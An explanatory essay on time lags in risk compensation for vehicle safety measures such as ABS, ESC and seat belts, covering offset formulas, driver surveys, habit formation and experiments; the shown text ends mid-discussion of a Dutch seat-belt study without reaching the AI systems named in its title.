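# Time lags in risk compensation, from safer cars to AI systems

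## Risk compensation and the delays within it

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk when they feel better protected, and less when they feel more exposed. Road safety researchers took up the idea because some measures prevented fewer crashes than engineers had predicted, and one explanation was that drivers had offset part of the extra safety by driving faster or leaving shorter gaps. This adjustment takes time because people have to get the safer product, notice the difference and then change a habit. The delay affects what a study of the measure will find.

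A driver replaces her old car with one that has better brakes. On the first morning, she leaves her usual gap and starts to slow for the junction at her usual spot. Some days later she has to stop hard, and the car stops sooner than she expected. After a few such stops, she has a new sense of how much road she needs. This gives her the first reason to follow more closely or brake later, but her habits may still take weeks to change. If she brakes gently on dry roads all year, she may never find out how quickly the new car can stop.

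*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review by Vrolix (2006), quotes a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks on what happens when better brakes shorten the stopping distance: "the driver soon learns this new zone" and keeps the same relative margin as before. The quoted passage does not specify how long this learning takes.

Drivers can compensate very soon after a car's performance changes if someone arranges for them to learn what it can do. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, describes an experiment that he and Herman ran in the 1970s. Drivers waited in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would still cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters switched the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration, and let each driver practise a few standing starts after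 every switch. Strong acceleration gave the drivers an extra margin of 0.50 seconds, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. But these drivers had already learned what the car could do from the practice starts, and most people who collect a new car get no such session.

### Naming and measuring the response

*Behavioural adaptation*, the broader term, usually covers any change in behaviour that follows a safety measure, whether the change increases or reduces the measure's benefit. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) quotes a 1990 definition that includes only behaviour that the people who introduced the measure did not intend. Risk compensation is narrower still, because it specifies a cause, the feeling of being safer or less safe. Evans objects to the term for that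 reason. A researcher who sees drivers speed up has observed a response but not its motive, which might be pleasure or a late appointment.

The *engineering effect* of a measure is the change in harm it would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. The *offset* is the share of that effect that changed behaviour cancels. A German researcher estimated the engineering effect of anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. The estimate, based on the crash records of cars without ABS, was that fitting it to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that early predictions for ABS assumed that stopping distance and control would improve while speeds and following distances stayed the same.

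Evans ties these quantities together in one line:

actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change

The number f stands for the response of road users. Suppose a measure should cut deaths by 20% on engineering grounds.

- If f = 0, drivers behave as before and deaths fall by the full 20%. Evans expects values very close to zero for measures that most drivers do not know about, such as protective beams inside car doors.
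- If f = −0.5, deaths fall by 10%. The offset is half.
- If f = −1, deaths do not fall at all, and the offset is complete.
- If f is below −1, the measure backfires. At f = −1.5 deaths rise by 10%.

Evans found a possible example of backfiring in a five-year American study of pedestrian crossings. Drivers hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even per pedestrian these had about twice as many victims. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safe while approaching drivers took no extra care, though a comparison between different crossings cannot entirely rule out that the painted ones were more dangerous to begin with. Values of f above zero are also possible. For compulsory seat belts, Evans puts f somewhere between −0.1 and 0.2, and suggests that buckling up may remind drivers that crashes happen.

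The Evans and Herman experiment measured margins in seconds, so it does not give a value of f for deaths. If drivers give back three quarters of a gain in margin, that does not necessarily cancel three quarters of the lives saved, because the relationship between margins and deaths need not be linear.

### Letting the response take time

Evans's f is a single number, and the driver with the new brakes shows what it leaves out. Her f was zero on the first morning and something else by the end of the year. A simple way to put this into the formula is to let f depend on t, the time since she began to use the new car:

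f(t) = 0 until a delay d has passed

f(t) = F(1 − e^(−(t−d)/τ)) after that

F is the value at which behaviour settles, and the delay d is the time before behaviour starts to change. τ (the Greek letter tau) determines how quickly it changes after that. One τ after the change begins, the driver has gone about 63% of the way to F, and after three τ about 95%. This is a teaching model, and there is no reason to expect real drivers to follow an exponential curve.

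An example with made-up but not absurd values shows the effect. The engineering effect is again a 20% cut in deaths, and every driver gets the safer car on the same day. F is −0.5, d is three months and τ is six months.

| Months since adoption | f | Cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 9 | −0.32 | 13.7% |
| 15 | −0.43 | 11.4% |
| 21 | −0.48 | 10.5% |
| Long run | −0.50 | 10% |

A study of the first twelve months would find an average cut of a little over 16%. This would suggest that drivers had cancelled less than a fifth of the benefit, although they would eventually cancel half.

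The curve also cannot represent a response that comes at once and then fades. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, discusses this pattern in countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, where drivers were extra careful until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. The curve treats all drivers alike, but *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance* (Martens and Jenssen, 2012) stresses that the amount of adaptation differs between groups of users and changes over time within the same driver.

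### Four lags

The wait between a safety measure and the full response to it has four parts, and they can differ enormously in length.

The *exposure lag* is the time until a person first uses the safer product. New devices tend to appear first in a few expensive models. Night-vision displays, for instance, entered the American market on the 2000 Cadillac DeVille, and anyone who buys ordinary used cars would have waited much longer to drive with one.

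The *perception lag* runs from first use until the person believes or feels that the risk has changed. Drivers notice better brakes at the first hard stop, but a change in the risk of a fatal crash is much harder to notice. Evans (2004), in *Measures to improve traffic safety*, calculates from American figures for 2002 that one driver died for every 172 million kilometres of driving, so somebody who drives 25,000 kilometres a year would need about 7,000 years to cover that distance. No driver could notice from her own experience that this risk had halved. For a hidden improvement such as door beams, the perception lag may never end.

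The *adjustment lag* comes next, and lasts from when people perceive the change until their behaviour settles at a new level. A driver can know that her car stops sooner and still brake at the old spot out of habit.

The *institutional lag* is the time until rules, limits or enforcement change in response. Legislators and police forces react to casualty figures or public pressure, and may do so long after drivers have finished adapting. An authority might raise the speed limit on a road that has become safer, or lower it because drivers have begun to speed there.

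In the formula, d corresponds roughly to the perception lag and τ to the pace of adjustment. The exposure lag does not appear, because the formula counts time from when each driver gets the car. This is a good reason to measure time since adoption where the data allow it. With calendar dates, the average combines drivers in their third year with a device and drivers who have never been in a car that has one, so it rises slowly and smoothly even if each driver changes within a week. A change in the rules would need a second curve that starts later.

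Some of these delays appear in a scheme by Martens and Jenssen, which, according to Mbelekani and Yang, divides adaptation to driver-assistance systems into a first encounter of one to six hours, learning over three to four weeks, trust over one to six months, adjustment over six to twelve months, and readjustment over one to two years. These phases begin when the driver first encounters the system, so they don't cover exposure. They also leave out institutions. They do suggest that a study of a few weeks will miss most of the process. Mbelekani and Yang treat how long a study needs to be as an open question.

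### How large the response finally is

Researchers disagree widely about F. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that American vehicle safety rules had not lowered the highway death rate at all, although, as Vrolix notes, his theory does not predict how large the offset should be. The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis does. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to their target risk, the level they accept in return for the benefits of an activity, so the offset is practically complete unless the target changes. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset in American data over time, but the engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it. Martens and Jenssen likewise hold that adaptation normally reduces the benefit without eliminating it. O'Neill and Williams, in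 *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, flatly reject Wilde's statement that road safety research had validated his theory. Evans's 1991 chapter goes further for some measures. He knows of no measurable response to a safety change that road users cannot see, and of little sign of a response to devices that only make crashes less harmful. Of these positions, a complete offset for every measure is by far the hardest to defend. Part of the disagreement disappears if F is defined for a particular measure and its users, since better brakes and door beams can have different values.

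### When "not yet" becomes an excuse

A lag exists only where there is a response. If F is zero, the curve is flat whatever the values of d and τ, so they cannot be estimated from any amount of data. Drivers do not adjust to beams they do not know are there, for example, so there is no adjustment time to measure.

Nobody can observe that F is exactly zero. As Evans points out, a study can only show that a response is smaller than some amount. So when researchers follow drivers for a year and find no change, the drivers may never respond, may have responded too weakly for the study to detect, or may not have started responding yet.

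If the theory of complete risk compensation sets no limit on how long drivers take to adjust, no result at any date counts against it. Suppose that a measure with an engineering effect of 20% cuts deaths by 20% in its first year. A believer in complete compensation can reply that drivers have not adjusted yet, and can give the same reply if the cut is still 20% after five or ten years. In Vrolix's summary of Wilde's theory, safety measures make no difference to the number of accidents "at least not over a longer period of time", and his diagram of the process includes a step labelled "lagged feedback". Neither gives the delay in months or years.

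Critics had also called the theory untestable on other grounds. Evans quotes Haight, who wondered whether it was meaningless, because nobody could test it, or simply false. Evans complains that its defenders gave up one observable claim after another. Elvik, whom Vrolix cites, finds both homeostasis and risk compensation too vague about the behaviour behind them. However, Hoyes et al. write in *Risk homeostasis theory* that the theory would be left in "conceptual ruins" by proof that people's weighing of benefits and costs plays no part in how they respond to a change in risk. This makes the theory's account of why people take risks testable, but it doesn't specify by when they should have adjusted.

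Some delays are too long to be plausible. American traffic deaths per kilometre travelled fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002, so a defender of Wilde's theory who attributed the missing compensation to drivers adapting slowly would have to allow them more than eighty years. The theory concerns risk per hour rather than per kilometre, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion brings such large differences close to zero. The defender can still answer that people's target risk fell over the century, and it may well have. But without a separate measurement of the target, that answer could explain away any missing compensation, just as an open-ended delay could.

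Even a study that measures the start of a response may not show how large the response will become. Shortly after d has passed, the curve is almost a straight line with slope F/τ, so a small, fast response looks much like a large, slow one. For example, one safety measure might have an offset that eventually reaches one half, with a τ of twelve months, while another has an offset that eventually becomes complete, with a τ of twenty-four. Three months after drivers begin to adjust, the 20% cut in deaths has shrunk to 17.8% in the first case and to about 17.7% in the second. No traffic study could tell these apart, even though in the long run the first measure saves half the lives that the engineers promised and the second saves none.

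A deadline fixed before the data come in would help. The prediction that drivers will cancel the whole benefit within three years of getting the device can be proved wrong, and so can the prediction that they will cancel less than a tenth of it in that time. People who doubt that compensation happens ought to commit to a deadline too, since a study that stops after six weeks would favor their view as much as an endless delay favors Wilde's.

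## How drivers learn that a car has become safer

The length of the perception lag depends on how the driver learns that the car is safer. She may feel the difference through the pedals and steering wheel, hear about it from somebody, or notice over the years that she crashes less often. She can feel stronger acceleration on the first day, but she could not learn anything reliable from her own crashes, even over a lifetime.

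### Feeling the change through the controls

A driver learns some things about a car by using its controls on every trip, such as how it accelerates, how it steers and how far its headlights reach. O'Neill and Williams, who otherwise dismiss Wilde's theory, accept that better brakes, headlights and handling give drivers direct and immediate feedback and may lead them to drive faster. They expect no such change from an airbag. It stays out of view until a serious crash and does not affect how the car drives before then. The same is true of a stronger body shell.

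Drivers can feel ABS working because the brake pedal pulses under the foot. But it activates only when a wheel is about to lock, and many people rarely brake that hard. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 2* (Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, 2001), a report for the American road safety agency, summarises a 1994 survey by Williams and Wells of about 1,000 owners of cars with ABS. In North Carolina, 62% of the owners said they had never activated it, compared with 36% in Wisconsin, where winters are harsher. The perception lag for the same brakes can therefore be much longer in a mild state than in a snowy one.

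The pulse is also easy to misread. In a 1996 NHTSA survey, 34% of drivers thought a vibrating pedal meant that something was wrong with the brakes, and another 30% did not know what it meant. A driver who mistakes the vibration for a fault may ease off the pedal when she should keep pressing, and decide afterwards that her new car brakes badly. Even drivers who recognise the pulse may not know what the system is for. Of 70 German taxi drivers in another survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 70% knew that a pulsing pedal meant ABS was responding, but only 23% knew that its main effect was to keep the car steerable under full braking.

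A car can also feel safer than it is. A quiet cabin and soft suspension can make 120 km/h feel slower without shortening the stopping distance. The psychologist Klebelsberg distinguished objective safety from subjective safety, meaning how safe people feel. In Vrolix's summary of his model, traffic becomes safer when objective safety rises and people do not feel correspondingly safer, and more dangerous when subjective safety exceeds objective safety. If the model is right, the best improvements are generally ones that drivers do not feel, though ABS is an exception because drivers have to know how to use it.

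### Being told

Drivers can hear that a car is safer before they own it, from an advertisement, a salesman, a newspaper road test or a neighbour who already has one. They probably get most of this information around the time of purchase. In early 1999 NHTSA's contractors interviewed 3,584 American car drivers by telephone. Those who believed that their car had ABS could give several reasons for thinking so; 57% said someone had told them when they bought the car, and 49% mentioned the light on the instrument panel. The light normally comes on briefly whenever the car is started, so drivers see it often, but they can learn from it only that the car has ABS. More than half of the owners in Williams and Wells's study said that nobody had talked to them about braking methods or how ABS works before they bought the car.

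What drivers hear about a safety feature can be wrong, or true only on some roads. In a 1998 survey of 1,392 Canadian drivers of cars with ABS, Collard and Mortimer found that close to 40% thought its purpose was to stop the car faster or to prevent all skids. In NHTSA's track tests, ABS shortened stops on most surfaces but lengthened them by an average of 27% on loose gravel. A driver who follows more closely on a gravel road because she has heard that ABS stops a car sooner is compensating for a benefit she does not have there.

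Many drivers do not know whether their car has ABS. In 1996, 57% of American drivers thought their vehicle had it, but only about 17% of light vehicles did. In the 1999 survey, 47% thought so and 18% did not know. Mazzae and colleagues put the true share by then at roughly half. That estimate looks too high, since owners replace only a small part of a country's cars each year, so the drivers' answers were probably less accurate than it suggests.

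Owning a car does not necessarily teach people what safety equipment it has. Lee-Gosselin, Fournier and Bechard (2001), in *Driver knowledge and beliefs about antilock brake systems*, interviewed 404 drivers in Quebec whose vehicles had been registered to the same person for at least eighteen months. They chose only models on which antilock brakes (ABS) were either standard or unavailable, so they could check the answers. About 25% of the drivers were wrong about whether they had ABS, so it would be a mistake to assume that every owner notices new brakes within a few months. Only a minority held beliefs about ABS that could change how they drove, and some of those beliefs would have led to more careful driving.

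Surveys differ on how many drivers know that their car has electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels when the car begins to slide off the path that the driver is steering. *Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) reports that 90% of drivers of cars with ESC knew they had it, based on a postal survey in Sweden in the autumn of 2008. Fewer than half of the 2,000 people approached replied, and about three quarters of those who did were men, so the average driver may well have known less. In Canada, 63% of the drivers of ESC cars from 2006 to 2008 knew that they had the system, and 23% had never heard of it. Of those who knew, 90% believed that it had made driving safer. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by McDonald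 and colleagues in which users of newer driver-assistance systems knew little about what the systems could do and relied on them far too much.

In the Swedish results, more than 35% of drivers without ESC wrongly said that they had it. If such a driver takes more risk because of this belief, she is less safe than before, since her car has no added protection to offset the risk. These mistaken beliefs also make compensation harder to detect. Suppose that believing they have ESC makes people drive faster. A researcher who compares cars with and without the system is then comparing a group in which 90% believe they have it with a group in which 35% do. The difference in speed between the groups will be only a little over half of the belief's actual effect.

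Vadeby also tested the possible effect of belief alone by asking drivers to imagine two situations. In one, they are in a hurry on a wet rural road and drive right up behind a slower car to make it speed up. In the other, they drive at 90 km/h through large puddles on a badly rutted road in pouring rain. Drivers said they would be more likely to do the first if they had ABS and the second if they had ESC. Each person answered both with and without the device in mind, which may have encouraged them to give different answers, and nobody observed them on a road. Vadeby points out that the answers might also reflect drivers' ideas of how the systems are meant to be used. Still, drivers did not need to have experienced the device to give a riskier answer.

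Drivers who don't understand a safety feature can miss part of the benefit that engineers expected. About half of the owners Williams and Wells surveyed in North Carolina, and a third of those in Wisconsin, said that they would pump the brake pedal in an emergency, which was sound practice with old brakes but is a mistake with ABS. Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, concluded from a large British survey of car owners that ABS could reduce accidents but had not fully done so, partly because many drivers knew little or nothing about it. A disappointing crash record for ABS might therefore come from misuse, from compensation or from both. The two should develop differently over time, because drivers will benefit more from ABS as they learn to use it properly but may offset some of that benefit by driving less carefully as they come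 to trust it.

### What a driver can learn from crashes

Crashes seem to be the most direct evidence of how safe a car is, but a driver has very few of them. If a driver crashes once every ten years on average, and a new car reduces that rate by 20%, the driver would have to count far more crashes than happen in a lifetime to be reasonably sure that the reduction was real.

Let μ be the number of crashes expected in the "before" period. In an "after" period of the same length, the expected number is 0.8μ. If crashes happen independently of each other, the variance of each count equals its expected value (a Poisson distribution). The difference between the two counts then has

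expected value = μ − 0.8μ = 0.2μ

variance = μ + 0.8μ = 1.8μ

A test at the 5% level accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing this test (80% power), the expected difference must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations out:

0.2μ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1.8μ)

μ = 2.80² × 1.8 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 353

A driver who crashes once every ten years would need about 3,500 years to have 353 crashes in the old car, and as long again in the new one. An insurer with 10,000 such cars expects 1,000 crashes a year, so it reaches 353 in about four months. The table repeats this calculation for other cases. For deaths, it uses Evans's American rate for 2002 and the same yearly distance per car as before.

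| Who is counting | What they count | Expected per year | Length of the "before" period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver | Crashes | 0.1 | 3,500 years |
| One driver | Near misses, at an assumed ten a year | 10 | 35 years |
| Insurer with 10,000 cars | Crashes | 1,000 | 4 months |
| Insurer with 10,000 cars | Driver deaths | 1.5 | 240 years |
| Country with 10 million cars | Driver deaths | 1,450 | 3 months |

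Even if a car halved her crashes, the driver would need a "before" period with 47 crashes, or 470 years, to detect the change from her own record. The insurer also has trouble measuring the change, because four winter months are not comparable with four summer months, and people who buy new models may differ from people who don't. Comparing cars with and without the feature over the same months would be better, but it would still show only the actual change in crashes, which already includes any compensation by drivers.

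A driver might accept weaker evidence than a significance test requires, but her own crash record provides hardly any. She has a 37% chance of going ten years without a crash at the old rate and a 45% chance at the new one. If she initially thought the car was equally likely to be safer or no different, ten years without a crash should raise her estimate of the probability that it is safer from 50% to about 55%.

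Experience gives a driver a long run of uneventful trips, which can mislead her badly. Suppose she starts to follow other cars so closely that her crash rate doubles from one in ten years to one in five. She still has an 82% chance of no crash in the first year. Most drivers who make this mistake will not crash that year, and may well conclude that the shorter gap is harmless.

Drivers also draw conclusions from crashes that did not happen. In Collard and Mortimer's survey, 27% of drivers said ABS had helped them avoid a collision in the previous two years, while nearly 7% said it had caused at least one. At the illustrative rate, a hundred drivers would have 20 crashes in two years, so a device that prevented a fifth of crashes would prevent four. Canadian winters may explain part of the gap between four and 27, but probably not most of it. A driver who feels the pedal pulse and stops just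 short of another car cannot know where she would have stopped without ABS, and it is natural to credit the system.

### When people are likely to compensate

In a lecture to injury researchers that appeared in 2000, Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure: visibility, effect, motivation and control. As Vrolix explains these conditions, road users are unlikely to compensate for a measure that they do not easily notice. The measure must also affect them, either physically, as when better brakes make driving easier, or by changing their attitude or how much risk they perceive. They must want to change their behaviour, which depends on their needs, preferences and habits. Finally, they must be free to change it. Drivers usually are, because the police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously.

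Drivers compensate only if every condition is met. An airbag fails mainly on effect, because it doesn't change the driving task. It is partly visible, since its owner has probably heard of it and can read the label on the steering wheel. She also has little motivation to respond, as O'Neill and Williams point out, since driving more recklessly would make her more likely to crash and damage her new car. ABS meets all of these conditions better, but only for drivers who have felt it work or heard about it. Some of them may also have to wait for a chance to respond. Of the owners Williams and Wells asked, 14% in North Carolina and 17% in Wisconsin said that with ABS they would drive in snow or ice that they used to avoid. If such an owner buys her car in April, she knows about the brakes at once but can't respond this way until the next winter.

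Motivation varies between drivers, and Vertlib and colleagues found some evidence that it matters. They matched every speeding ticket Israeli police issued in 2018 to 6,318 car models. They studied devices that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, get too close to the car in front or come near a pedestrian. Models with such a device had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the type of car, the number on the road and the distance they covered. But when they took account of parking tickets, as a sign of how readily people break traffic rules, the association remained only among those prone to violations. The data describe models rather than individual drivers, so people who like to drive fast may have chosen cars with more equipment.

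### Responding without knowing what changed

Elvik, again in Vrolix's summary, adds a condition missing from Hedlund's list. People are more likely to respond to a measure if they had already adapted to the danger it removes. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will tend to speed up when the authorities widen it. They may not be able to explain why.

In *Explicit and implicit processes in behavioural adaptation to road width*, Lewis-Evans and Charlton (2006) varied the width of a simulated road and recorded drivers' speed and position on it. On the narrowed road, drivers slowed down and rated the risk as higher, but they showed a "marked inability" to tell that the width was different. Lewis-Evans and Charlton take this as support for the view that drivers normally perceive no risk and adjust without conscious deliberation once something begins to feel wrong.

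This experiment tested a response to more danger. In *What determines drivers' speed?*, Melman, Abbink and colleagues found the matching response to less danger when their 24 drivers went faster in a simulator with wider lanes. The change in speed alone doesn't show whether those drivers could have said why.

Mazzae and colleagues thought it difficult to claim that drivers were adapting to ABS when they knew so little about it. The simulator result partly weakens that argument, since drivers can evidently adapt without being aware of the cause. But something must still change what they perceive or believe. The edges of the road are always in view, so a driver can perceive a change in width even if she never puts it into words. ABS provides no such continuous signal, because it does nothing until a wheel is about to lock, and an airbag provides no signal at all.

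The perception lag can therefore end even if the driver cannot name the cause. A researcher who relies on a questionnaire to find the end of the lag may date it much too late. The drivers in the simulator would have said that the road was the same as before, even though they had already changed their speed.

Gamble and Walker (2016) make a bolder claim in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*. They fitted volunteers with an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and presented the helmet only as part of the apparatus. Those wearing the helmet scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking and sensation seeking, though it could not protect them from anything in the task. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously activated ideas of safety. Effects of this kind have often failed to replicate, and a short laboratory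 session cannot show whether the effect would last in someone who wears a helmet every day. The study is much weaker evidence about what happens in traffic than the road-width experiment.

### The missing thermostat

Wilde compares risk homeostasis to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and sends a signal to the furnace. O'Neill and Williams object that drivers have no comparable mechanism. In the passage they quote from Wilde, people's actions over a year add up to that year's accident rate, which influences how much risk people perceive and therefore what they do next. O'Neill and Williams ask how the rate is supposed to reach an individual driver, and whether enough motorists study the accident statistics each year. Their objection is supported by the fact that drivers cannot learn the rate from their own crashes, since one driver would need 3,500 years to detect a 20% change.

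A defender of risk compensation can reply that a driver can feel when her car stops sooner, and that if the dealer tells her about electronic stability control, she can act on what she hears, whether or not it is true. O'Neill and Williams largely accept this for changes that drivers can feel, but they think a simple model of the driving task can explain such cases without assuming that anyone monitors risk. The driver Gibson and Crooks described in 1938, who keeps a constant relative margin, need not think about danger at all.

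The reply supports risk compensation much better than it supports homeostasis. A driver can feel that better brakes let her stop in a shorter distance, but she can't feel how much her risk of a crash has fallen, or how much of that reduction she cancels by following more closely. A thermostat switches the furnace off when the room reaches the set temperature, but she has no comparable signal to stop adjusting. She might stop adjusting long before she has used up the safety benefit, or go well past that point, like the driver who trusts her ABS on gravel. With such poor information, millions of drivers are very unlikely to all return to exactly their original level of risk.

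## Changes in driving during the first weeks and months

After noticing that her new car stops sooner, a driver may start to follow other cars more closely. She probably does this on purpose at first, but some months later she may keep the shorter gap without thinking about her brakes. The adjustment lag covers this whole change, from deliberate choice to habit. Psychologists have measured how long new habits take to form, though mostly habits like flossing or eating fruit. Hardly any studies have followed drivers for as long as a year, and in the best one that did, speed and following distance changed on different schedules.

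### From a choice to a habit

A habit is something people do automatically when a familiar situation prompts it. People form habits by repeating an action in the same setting until they associate the two, according to *Exploratory study of the impact of perceived reward on habit formation*. The psychologists Lally and Gardner divide this process into four stages, in which a person decides to act, does so, repeats the action and finally does it without deliberating. For example, a driver with better brakes decides that she can brake later, does so at the next junction, and repeats it on every trip until it feels normal.

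Lally and colleagues (2010) asked people to take up a healthy eating, drinking or exercise habit and to report how automatic it felt. Early repetitions added a lot, later ones added less, and eventually further repetition made no difference. Without its initial delay, the curve for the driver's response to her new car has this shape:

A(t) = A_max × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here A(t) is how automatic the behaviour feels after t days, and A_max is the level at which it stops rising. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median participant took 66 days to reach 95% of A_max, with individual times ranging from 18 to 254 days. The curve reaches 95% after about three τ, so τ is roughly 22 days for the median participant, 6 for the fastest and 85 for the slowest.

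| Days since the start | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 69% | 27% | 8% |
| 28 | 99% | 72% | 28% |
| 90 | 100% | 98% | 65% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

If drivers behaved like this, a four-week study would capture nearly three quarters of the median driver's change but little more than a quarter of the change in the driver who adapts most slowly.

Singh and colleagues searched for every experiment on forming health habits and found 20, with 2,601 participants. Only four reported how long a habit took to form. In a study of healthy eating by Keller and colleagues, the median was 59 days among the 23% of participants who reached the threshold for a habit. People who stretched every morning needed 106 days on average, and those who stretched in the evening needed 154. Singh and colleagues conclude that two to five months is typical and reject the popular figure of 21 days.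 In their meta-analysis, habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations, but they could not combine the durations because too few studies had measured them and the results differed too much.

The longest times are the least certain. The studies that tracked habits closely, including Lally's, ran for about three months, according to *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*. A figure of 254 days must therefore come from extending a fitted curve well past the last observation. *HabitWalk*, a trial on walking habits, warns that researchers usually choose the shape of the curve before they fit it. A smooth curve that levels off would hide a habit that grew in jumps or was about to collapse.

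These durations may not carry over to driving. Participants typically performed the new behaviour once a day, but a commuter may slow down behind another car thirty times a day. If repetitions matter more than days, she would reach 66 by the third day. Changes in traffic and weather from one trip to the next could slow the process, since *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* found that people form habits more easily when the setting stays the same. The driver also has an old habit to lose. Singh and colleagues left out studies of people giving something up, and researchers know much less about how habits fade than about how they form.

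The habit studies measure how long a new behavior takes to feel automatic, rather than when it starts. People who take up flossing, for example, start on the first day. For risk compensation, the start matters more, because a driver's risk changes as soon as she shortens her gap to the car ahead, and she can do that deliberately on the first day. So 66 days might describe how long a closer gap takes to become routine, but it should not be read as the time drivers need to start compensating.

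### Adjusting with and without being told

Levelt (1992), in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers* ("Decision processes of road users"), describes an experiment by the Dutch researcher W. R. Janssen that tested how quickly people change a deliberate choice. Participants sat at a computer and chose a driving speed for each simulated month. They began each month with a fixed wage and lost money for every hour on the road, so driving faster saved money. But the chance of a crash rose with the cube of speed, and the cost of a crash rose with the square. After each choice, the screen showed what the hours had cost, whether there had been a crash and how much money was left. Participants kept 1% of their earnings.

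After 100 rounds, Janssen halved the chance of a crash at every speed. The participants he told about this returned almost immediately to the risk per hour they had accepted before. Those he did not tell ran 40% less risk than before at first, and still 20% less after another 100 rounds. Risk would have fallen by 50% if nobody had changed speed, so the uninformed participants had offset a fifth of the expected reduction at first and three fifths by the end. In a second experiment, with 200 rounds after the change, the uninformed group returned fully to its old level of risk. The first experiment had therefore ended too early to show the full offset.

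The rounds do not translate into driving time. Taken literally, 200 simulated months are nearly seventeen years. Levelt also points out that squeezing a month into one round made crashes fairly frequent, so participants could learn from them in a way that real drivers cannot. The speeds that kept risk constant were close to those that earned the most money, so participants may have been maximising their pay without tracking risk at all.

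Telling people about a change does not always make them adapt to it right away. Janssen told another group of participants that each hour on the road would now cost half as much, which gave them a reason to slow down. At first they took more risk, and they reached the predicted reduction only in the last 50 of the 200 rounds. Levelt reports a suspicion that the explanation was inadequate, so participants had to work out for themselves what the change meant. A driver who hears that her car has a new safety system may also have to work out what that means for her driving.

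Nor does a short session necessarily understate the final response. Hoyes et al. found that people in a driving simulation overcompensated on some behaviours.

### Fifteen laps in a go-kart

Seat belts are a good test of the adjustment lag because drivers can feel a belt as soon as they fasten it. For his doctoral dissertation, *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering* (1986), Streff had 56 students drive a go-kart round an oval clay track about 100 metres long. Each student drove two sets of 15 laps, with each set taking around five minutes. One group wore a belt for both sets, another for neither, a third for only the first, and a fourth for only the second. Streff and his supervisor, Geller, published the experiment in 1988 as *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*.

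In the first set, belted and unbelted students drove at about the same speed, so that comparison showed no risk compensation. Nearly everyone drove faster in the second set, having had more practice, but the students who had just put on a belt sped up more than those who had worn one all along. Streff found signs of compensation when he compared each driver's second set with his or her first.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. Some people drive fast and others slowly whatever they are wearing, and these differences can hide the effect of a belt when a researcher compares two groups. Comparing each driver's change removes them. If r is the correlation between a driver's results in the two sets, then

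drivers needed to compare changes ÷ drivers needed to compare groups once = 2 × (1 − r)

The number of times a student pressed the brake pedal had a correlation of 0.76 between the sets. With a correlation that high, comparing changes takes about half as many drivers. The advantage disappears if the correlation is below 0.5.

Streff preferred a psychological explanation, that people feel a belt's protection only when they can compare wearing one with not wearing one. In the first set, belted students did not feel significantly safer than unbelted ones. In the second set they did, and the students who had taken their belts off felt less safe than before. Geller later argued in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* that comparing groups can test the theory only indirectly, because the theory concerns what people do after their own sense of safety changes.

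The evidence for compensation is weaker than Streff's abstract suggests. The students who put on a belt had been the slowest group in the first set, so they had the most room to get faster. Their increase in speed was significantly larger than that of only one of the other three groups. In the second set, the students who had switched and those who had not did not differ reliably in speed. The students who took off their belts felt less safe but did not slow down, contrary to Streff's prediction.

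Still, if the response was real, it appeared within minutes. Lap times were steady throughout the second set, so there was no sign that the response was still growing. But if it depends on a recent comparison, it might also fade quickly, because someone who has worn a belt every day for a month has no recent unbelted drive to compare with. The lack of a difference between groups in the first set is equally hard to extend to longer periods, since it covers about five minutes of driving.

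### A year of wearing a belt

Janssen (1994), in *Seat belt wearing and driving behaviour*, followed people for much longer and on real roads. He wanted to learn why the Dutch belt law had reduced deaths by less than expected. He used an instrumented car to record how people drove on a motorway. (Levelt gives the length of the route as more than 100 km, while Janssen's abstract gives it as 10 km.) Drivers who normally did not wear a belt drove the route once with a belt and once without. They then had to make two lane changes as fast as they could, and to brake as late as possible in front of an obstacle. Janssen also wanted regular wearers to drive without a belt, but most refused.

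In this first session, the non-wearers averaged 112.3 km/h with a belt and 111.1 km/h without. The regular wearers, also belted, averaged 109.4 km/h. Putting on a belt made the non-wearers 1.2 km/h faster, but comparing belted regular wearers with unbelted non-wearers would have shown the belted drivers going 1.7 km/h slower. People who like to drive fast were less likely to wear belts, and this hid the smaller effect of the belt itself.

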